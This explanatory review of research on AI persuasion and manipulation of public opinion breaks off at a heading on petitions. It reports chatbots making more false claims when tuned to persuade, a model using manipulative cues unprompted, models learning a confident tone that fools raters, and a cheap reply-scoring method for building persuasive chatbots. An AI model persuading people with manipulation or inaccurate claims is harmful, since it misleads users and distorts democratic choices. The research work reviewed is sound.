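# AI, public opinion and unintended effects on society: how near-term risks arise and what the evidence shows

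## What counts as manipulating public opinion, and what counts as an unintended consequence?

Manipulating public opinion with AI means using it deliberately to shift the views of large numbers of people, as a government, party or company can do. An unintended consequence is social harm that nobody wanted, as when a chatbot that its makers tuned to keep people talking leaves some users dependent on it. Both are near-term risks of AI, meaning harms that are possible with systems that exist now or that developers expect to build within a few years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, uses the related phrase "emerging risks" and says that some of these have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain.

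### What a large language model is

Most of the systems in question are large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. In pre-training, developers train the model on text from across the internet, adjusting its internal connections until it predicts the next word well. It can then plausibly continue almost any document, including a campaign speech or a scam letter. Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they liked more frequent. Finally, the developer adds a chat window, filters and often web search to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

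A language model picks up its habits of arguing from training text and human raters, rather than from a written set of rules. The text contains plenty of manipulation, for example in novels, and the raters reward answers that seem good to them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point to the authoritative tone in which language models often give wrong answers. Models may have learned this tone because it fooled the raters.

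### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. In fair persuasion, which philosophers call rational persuasion, the speaker offers reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment, often without their noticing. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also treat deception as a form of manipulation and manipulation as a form of persuasion. Coercion is separate from all three because it removes a person's options but leaves their judgment intact.

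Manipulation does not require lying. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from taking a flight can list real, recent plane crashes.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation by concealment rather than falsehood, writing that "manipulation is hidden influence". They mean intentional and covert influence on people's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by asking themselves what was moving them. A nutrition label is not manipulative by this definition, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be, though the benefit could still justify doing so. Susser and his co-authors were writing after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that critics accused of profiling voters and aiming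 advertisements at their "inner demons". They argue that manipulation does its deepest harm to autonomy, because it leads people to act for reasons that are not their own, and democracy depends on people deciding for their own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to demonstrate it empirically.

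A more awkward problem for the hidden-influence account is that some manipulation seems to be open. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that they are hard to miss. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses a political example, the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Critics often cite it as manipulation, yet its appeal to fear was obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most open cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, but that seems a poor fit for an advertisement that depended entirely on viewers feeling afraid.

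Some philosophers therefore look for secrecy in the purpose of the influence rather than in its method. This approach suits chatbots because users generally know they are talking to a machine but may not know what its objective is. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see.

### Four tests, and a chatbot that argues for a candidate

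Carroll and colleagues propose four things to look for in an AI system: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle on a definition of manipulation.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. The raters cannot check every fact, and they tend to prefer answers full of specifics. After release, a voter asks about an upcoming election, and the chatbot argues for one candidate with thirty claims, six of which are false. Nobody at the company favours that candidate, and no campaign has paid for anything.

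A system has an **incentive** to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. To check for one, researchers can draw a diagram of what the system does, what its actions affect and what earns reward. If a path runs from action to reward through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. Here the path runs from the answer, through the rater's impression of it, to the rating. Sounding convincing raises the rating, but accuracy raises it only where the rater can check. The model carries the habit that raters rewarded into its answers to the voter, who played no part in the training. An incentive does not prove manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. A model can also manipulate without an incentive, by imitating manipulative text.

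**Intent.** Carroll and his co-authors attribute intent to a system if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning toward some objective, without making any claim about the system's mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise holds that intent in this sense does not require human-like reasoning. If the chatbot drops a false claim when the voter objects, replaces it with another that helps the same candidate, and does so across thousands of conversations, that looks like intent. If its errors are random and help nobody in particular, the chatbot is unreliable but not manipulative. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the difference. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes a more legal approach and suggests inferring intent from the designer, the product or the user, or asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases.

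**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The voter knows she is talking to a machine and can see which candidate it supports, but she does not know which six claims are false or that it argues this way because raters liked similar answers. The influence is therefore partly covert, and there is no general rule for how unaware someone must be for influence to count as manipulation.

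By one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. If false claims led a voter to abandon a candidate she would have chosen on accurate information, the harm is fairly clear. If she would have voted the same way anyway, the harm is much less clear, and supporters of the two candidates will judge it differently. Akbulut and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of harm. *Process harm* occurs whenever a system tries to subvert someone's judgment, even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, since its ban on certain manipulative techniques applies only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

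The hypothetical chatbot clearly meets the incentive test and partly meets the covertness test. An investigator would need more facts to tell whether it meets the other two. None of the four tests requires that a person meant to manipulate the voter, so a system may manipulate people even if nobody intended it to.

Some experimental evidence supports a milder version of this. Akbulut and her co-authors gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal of winning people over to one side of a public policy question. In one condition, they did not tell it to use manipulative tactics and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Even so, 8.8% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they told the model to use such cues, the figure rose to 30.3%. Another AI model identified the cues, and the researchers had compared its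 judgments with human ones. People chose the goal in both conditions, so there was a human purpose behind the manipulation, but in the first condition nobody had asked for the tactics.

### When a harm is unintended

An unintended consequence is a harmful effect that neither the makers nor the users of an AI system were aiming at. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. They count harm as intentional when someone builds a system to spread misinformation or repurposes an innocent one to do so, and as unintentional when a tool built in good faith does damage, even if users contributed by unknowingly misusing it. Unintentional harm can affect a whole society, either by mistake or, as Critch and Russell (2023) add in *TASRA*, as a side effect that makers knowingly allow in pursuit of profit or influence.

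By this standard the election chatbot is a case of unintended harm, even if it manipulates, because "unintended" refers to the aims of the people behind the system, while the four tests concern how the system behaves. If a campaign secretly paid the company to favour its candidate, the case would become deliberate misuse. The voter could read the same thirty claims in both cases and have no way to tell them apart.

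### Three routes to public opinion

AI can reach people's opinions through the message they receive, the apparent crowd around them, or the source they consult.

The *message* is the most familiar route. AI can write an article, generate a video or hold a conversation that makes a case. In a conversation, unlike in older propaganda, the system can answer a person's particular objections.

The *apparent crowd* influences people by changing what they believe others think. Susser and colleagues list this "bandwagon effect" among the mental shortcuts that manipulators exploit. Noggle calls it "social proof" and cites its use in Nazi Germany. An operator can use a language model to post as many invented people who seem to have reached the same view independently. No single comment has to persuade anyone, because the apparent agreement can persuade them. A false impression of public opinion can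 also arise without an operator. If a social media feed promotes angry posts because they hold attention, readers may conclude that the public is angrier than it is.

The *source* is whatever people turn to when they want to find something out, such as a search engine, a news feed or, increasingly, a chatbot. A search engine determines which options its users see, and Carroll and colleagues note that a system people rely on can exert power over them by hiding some results. Hiding results involves no false statement that a fact-checker could find. Sources are already under commercial pressure. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI conversations.

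### How researchers measure an effect

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers assign paid participants at random to see or discuss something and then ask for their views. Suppose half of 10,000 adults talk to a chatbot that argues for a candidate, and the other half, the control group, talk to a chatbot about gardening. At the start, 40% of each group support the candidate. Afterwards, 44% of the first group and 41% of the control group do.

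The effect is the gap between the groups at the end, which is three percentage points (not "three per cent", because 44 is about 7% more than 41). Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed a four-point rise to the chatbot. But support also rose by a point among people who had discussed gardening, perhaps because of that day's news, so the chatbot cannot account for the whole rise. The number of participants matters too. With 5,000 people in each group, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about two points, but with 500 in each it could easily produce a gap of three.

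Many studies ask for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. If the chatbot group in the same experiment gives the candidate an average of 51 and the control group 48, the gap is 3 points. Whether that is large depends on how widely people's answers vary, which the standard deviation measures. In a bell-shaped spread, about two-thirds of answers lie within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation is 25, the effect is 3 ÷ 25, or 0.12 standard deviations. Researchers can compare that number with the result of a study that used a seven-point scale.

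A result also depends on what the control group did. In the Google DeepMind study, which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, the control group read one-sided cards. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation with an AI adds to one-sided reading, which is a stricter test than comparing it with a chat about gardening. To measure actions as well as stated opinions, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants in the policy experiments to sign a petition and to donate part of their bonus to a civic group. The researchers had invented the group, and participants could not leave the browser window to look it up.

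In ordinary life, people can ask a friend, read an opposing view or close the chat after one reply, which participants in a laboratory experiment may not be able to do. A field experiment also assigns people at random, but it studies them in ordinary or near-ordinary conditions of use. For instance, researchers might give only some voters access to a chatbot for the length of a campaign, then compare them with the others on election day. Such studies are slow and expensive, but some kinds of manipulation may show up only over long periods, so a single session would miss them. Researchers also need access to the most widely used systems, and Carroll and colleagues observe that the companies running them have no obvious incentive to let independent researchers examine them.

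## How does a conversation with an AI change political views?

A chatbot changes political views mainly by making many specific claims in favour of one side. Most of these claims are true, but the false ones seem to persuade people about as well. Chatbots also tend to make more false claims when researchers try to make them more persuasive.

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of survey experiments published on 4 December 2025. In *Nature*, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues reported on chatbots that campaigned for candidates in three national elections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, compared 19 language models on 707 political issues to find out what makes some more persuasive than others. Lin and the cognitive scientist David Rand worked on both, so the two are not wholly independent.

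### Chatbots that campaigned for a candidate

The American experiment took place about two months before the 2024 presidential election, with some 2,300 participants. They rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale and explained it in writing, and the researchers passed the explanation to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for Harris or for Trump over three rounds of messages and instructed it to be positive, respectful and fact-based. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

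Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of the video advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect. Waldron (2026) puts it at 1.5 points in the Cornell University article *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, while Czarnek gave 2.3 points in an interview for Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate moved only slightly, perhaps because they had little room left to move up the scale.

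The effects were much larger elsewhere. In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a chatbot for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in the week before the April 2025 election. In Poland, 2,118 people did the same for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in the two weeks before the presidential vote in May. In both countries, voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. A smaller American experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, produced shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*

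A candidate's average rating can shift by 10 points without any voter changing sides. For example, everyone who had rated him at 20 might now rate him at 30 and still intend to vote against him.

Opinions on the American presidential race were much harder to shift. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary on both studies, explains this by pointing out that people hold firmer views on a famous candidate with a clear party label than on a policy they have seldom thought about. By late 2024, few Americans can have lacked information about Trump. The results fit this explanation, because the chatbots persuaded people more when they discussed a candidate's policies than personality.

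Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts by running versions of the Canadian and Polish chatbots that could not cite any. The effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. They then looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the chatbots' messages. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive.

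### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three larger experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. These had 76,977 participants, or 42,357 different people, since some took part more than once. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that tried to move them to one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across all the conditions tested was 9.4 points.

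They then varied four things: the size of the model, its post-training, its instructions and what it knew about the person.

Each tenfold increase in pre-training computation, the usual measure of model size, was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. The pattern was clear among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, but they found no reliable pattern among the commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that a model with a hundred times the computation of the largest models of the day would gain only 3.2 points.

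**Post-training.** The researchers tried to make models more persuasive by training them to imitate about 9,000 of the study's most persuasive dialogues, but this had almost no effect. They had more success with a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the second model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to the open models' starting effect of 7.3 points, but only 0.6 points to the commercial models' effect, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

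The scoring method selects replies only by how likely they are to change what someone believes, which is the incentive that Carroll and colleagues tell researchers to look for. The method is also cheap, and it helped make a model of 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's cooperation, and the safeguards on that company's models would not stop it.

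Each chatbot received one of eight prompts at random. The plainest prompt, to be as persuasive as possible, shifted views by 8.3 points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6, the most of the eight. Two techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than the plain prompt: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering any argument. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may fail only when an AI uses them, for instance because people doubt that a machine cares about their answers.

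Tailoring the chatbot's messages to each person added little to their effect, although after the Cambridge Analytica scandal many people expected tailored messages to be the main danger. The researchers tried three ways of giving the chatbot a profile of the person, including age, gender, party, ideology and the person's own explanation of their view. On average, this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. Lin and colleagues found no detectable gain.

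A gain of 0.4 points might matter across millions of people, but it is small compared with what changing the prompt alone achieved. However, the profiles contained far less information than a company has when it holds years of someone's messages, so the experiments don't show what a chatbot could do with that much material.

### How far factual claims explain the effect

To see why some versions were more persuasive, the researchers counted the checkable claims the chatbots made, 466,769 in total. Prompts that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the versions tested, and 75% among the commercial models. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims in an average conversation, compared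 with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

This is strong evidence that information matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims itself changes opinions, because the researchers randomly assigned prompts rather than claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or the quality of its arguments, and either could also change opinions.

Later results give another reason for caution. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same fact-heavy prompt on newer models in two American experiments with 19,145 participants. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models substantially less so. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people on its side by 17 percentage points with a plain prompt and by only 13 with the fact-heavy one. For all four models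 in that experiment combined, the prompt made no clear difference. Newer models may already use plenty of facts without being told to, though that would not explain why the prompt made the GPT models less persuasive.

### More persuasive and less accurate

A chatbot that persuades through facts could be fairly benign if the facts were right. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search rate each claim for accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of the claims and largely agreed with the model. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not.

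The changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% with the fact-heavy prompt. That version was more persuasive than the earlier GPT-4o, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. Using the scoring model to choose replies also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2 percentage points.

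Rand's explanation is that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making false ones. If so, the false claims are a by-product of the method and not the reason it works. The researchers found some support for this when they told one model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. After allowing for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that false claims were more persuasive than true ones. But Argyle reads both studies as showing that people were just as likely to accept false information as true.

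Models can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made models about 5 percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive. Developers could presumably reward accuracy as well as persuasiveness, but a campaign that cared only about winning would have little reason to.

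To estimate what such a campaign might achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation it predicted would be most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% were inaccurate, or about seven false claims per conversation. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one false claim. The hypothetical election chatbot in the previous section, with six false claims out of thirty, had a lower error rate (20%) than the chatbots in the 500 selected conversations.

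Most claims in the *Nature* study were accurate, but in all three countries chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than chatbots for their opponents, even though the chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts. The researchers confirmed this imbalance with politically balanced groups of ordinary people, which makes it harder to attribute to a biased fact-checking model. Czarnek suggests that the models reproduce a pattern in what people share online, since earlier American research found that users on the right share more misleading content.

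### Does it have to be a conversation?

An earlier study seems to contradict part of this. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration and one on whether teachers' political views have a place in the classroom. Each had more than 1,800 participants. GPT-4 tried to persuade them in one of four ways:

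- a single generic message;
- a single message that used what the participant had said about themselves;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions and encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

All four methods moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message, although the researchers had expected each method to beat the one before it.

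The findings on tailoring are compatible. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, and Hackenburg and colleagues later found a gain of less than half a point, which took a much larger sample to detect.

The findings on whether conversation persuades more than a static message are harder to reconcile. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5. Gains that large should have shown up in the earlier study, but they didn't. The two studies used different models and covered different issues. The earlier study covered immigration and schools, which are among the most divisive subjects in American politics, whereas the British experiments covered hundreds of topics, many of them obscure.

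The most likely explanation, though, is what the chatbots said. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of conversation itself, and they checked that the core arguments were much the same in all four conditions. The motivational interview offered no new information. If a conversation persuades mainly because it gives the chatbot time to present more evidence and answer particular doubts, then a conversation that makes the same arguments as a short message should be little more persuasive than the message. No experiment has yet tested this explanation in a direct comparison, but it would account for both results.

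Some of the change lasts at least a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In the *Nature* study, about a third remained after a similar interval. Because most of the effect of one short conversation faded within weeks, a campaign would gain more by reaching people just before a vote than months earlier. Neither result shows what repeated conversations would do.

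### The same method can correct false beliefs

The idea that facts from a chatbot can shift a stubborn belief first drew wide attention through research on a more hopeful use, reducing belief in conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced this belief by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, which are very large effects for a short conversation. Many psychologists had thought that evidence would not change believers' minds because they hold on to such theories for reasons of identity or distrust.

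In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers later tried to find out why it works (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). They asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. An AI model restated the belief in a sentence, participants rated how sure they were of it from 0 to 100, and a chatbot then argued against it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 participants, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

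| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only removing facts made a clear difference. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed smaller effects from the framing of the conversation. Even so, conversations with short replies contained about a third fewer claims, yet belief fell at least as far, which counts against the idea that more claims always persuade better. A few facts that answer the believer's own reasons may be enough to reduce belief in a conspiracy theory.

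A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, added a control group who talked to the AI about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation about the conspiracy theory and by 1.4 points in the control group. Of those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% leaned against it afterwards, compared with 1.5% in the control group. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, so conversation seems to help here too, but not by much.

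People do not seem to change their minds mainly because they defer to a machine. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes an experiment in which 955 people talked to the same kind of chatbot, some of whom believed it was a human expert. The chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs equally well either way. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more, but even those with low trust shifted their beliefs by nearly 11 points.

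Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports a different result from experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that some of them thought was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more often, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. The two findings can both be right. Whether people resist may matter a good deal on questions with few relevant facts, and many political questions are partly of that kind.

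AI can persuade people to believe false claims as well as true ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The chatbot argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others. With its safeguards removed, it raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version with OpenAI's safeguards had very similar results. Participants also rated the chatbot higher when it argued for the conspiracy, and came away trusting AI more.

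## Is AI more persuasive than skilled people, and does it change what people do?

In typed conversations, recent AI systems change opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do, largely because they can write so much so quickly. They can also lead people to sign real petitions and give small sums to charity. But the chatbots that change opinions most don't reliably produce the most action.

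Until 2025, AI and human persuaders appeared about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between studies, and five of the seven studies tested models no newer than GPT-4.

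One of the seven, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), gave both quiz takers and human persuaders a financial incentive. Online workers earned money for answering ten quiz questions correctly while a persuader in a chat window pushed them towards a right or wrong answer, and human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with humans 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider when the persuader pushed a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%), although Claude's influence faded over repeated questions and the humans' did not. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, so the experiment didn't test AI against skilled persuaders.

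### Contests against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100. They were then randomly matched with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. They chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated the stance again, while a control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The six AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all used the fact-heavy prompt from the earlier British experiments.

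The researchers found talented amateurs by holding a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and inviting roughly the top tenth to compete. The debaters, including four world champions, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten issues by vote. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000.

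| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
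| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | £30 an hour, plus about £10 per conversation | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each had shifted the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. Compared with AI in the same experiment each time, the gap shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table uses AI's average across all three experiments.)

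Some people could be more persuasive than AI even if the average person is not, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, four below AI. That method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, so it could understate the effect of an unusually persuasive person. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were high enough to suggest that the person had beaten AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16. AI also led on all ten issues. Among people who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

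### Holding AI to human speed and length

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI models sent 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a restricted version of AI, which waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

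When the amount it could write was restricted, the AI was roughly as good as a coached champion, so its advantage came from writing more. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, which fits the earlier evidence on factual claims. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was. If charm or apparent empathy had given the AI its lead, those last two ratings should have fallen most. The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the humans did in these contests, which is evidence against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that language models win by sounding more certain.

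The test changed speed and length together, so their separate effects are unknown. The match was also inexact, because people averaged 6.4 turns with the restricted AI but only 4.7 with the coached debaters. The human persuaders had an unusual handicap too, since the platform blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, and they could not start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers might do better.

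The contests all took place in text, where a reader can skim 300 words that arrive at once. AI may lose much of its advantage in speech, because listeners can't skim and a human persuader can also use their voice and face. The contests also paired strangers, and people may give more weight to a friend or a doctor. But a campaign that uses text has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so AI's lead matters in practice there.

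### Comparing models with each other and with a video

Campaigns buy advertisements more often than they send champion debaters to talk to voters. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a video in the benchmark that tested the fact-heavy prompt on newer models. In August 2025, some of their American participants watched a 43-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3.

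On the minimum wage, the chatbots gained 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a human advertisement. This comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the researchers used a figure from their own earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants.

The ranking of companies was fairly stable. The November experiment included only people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start, so the two columns below are not directly comparable.

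| Model family | August 2025, immigration (percentage points) | November 2025, both issues (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 22.4 (Sonnet 4) | 18.7 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| GPT | 19.0 (GPT-4.1) | 15.6 (GPT-5) |
| Gemini | 20.9 (2.5 Flash) | 14.7 (Gemini 3) |
| Grok | 18.8 (Grok 4) | 11.8 (Grok 4) |

Claude ranked first and Grok last in both experiments, though many of the gaps between models are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest gap was on the minimum wage in November, when Claude led Grok by 6 points. GPT and Gemini were effectively tied. Across both experiments, the researchers recorded only one refusal, in a conversation where Claude declined to argue its assigned side.

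Chen and his co-authors also looked at which chatbot behaviors were associated with persuasion. Urging people to do something, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association with opinion change, and GPT-5 did this most when it had the plain prompt. This may partly explain why the fact-heavy prompt made GPT models less persuasive. But a chatbot may suggest calling a representative only once someone is already starting to agree, so the suggestion could just as easily be a result of persuasion as a cause.

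People spent much more time with the chatbots than with the video. A typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. This is a reasonable comparison of two things a campaign might offer a voter, but it does not compare human and AI arguments of equal length. A campaign's effect also depends on how many people it reaches. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which tested older models, concluded that campaigns could scale up their traditional methods much more easily than AI conversations.

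### Raising money for charity

A change of opinion may not change what people do, so the fourth contest measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and had them raise money for the same charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

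Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave larger amounts.

The AI clearly won on the task as set, but *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, argues that the result may not generalise to real donations because the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound. The medium probably also put them at a disadvantage, since canvassers normally work face to face.

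Little of the effect lasted. The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026 and offered the donation group another £1 bonus. About four and a half months after the original conversation, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave. In the opinion experiments, after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

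### Signing a real petition

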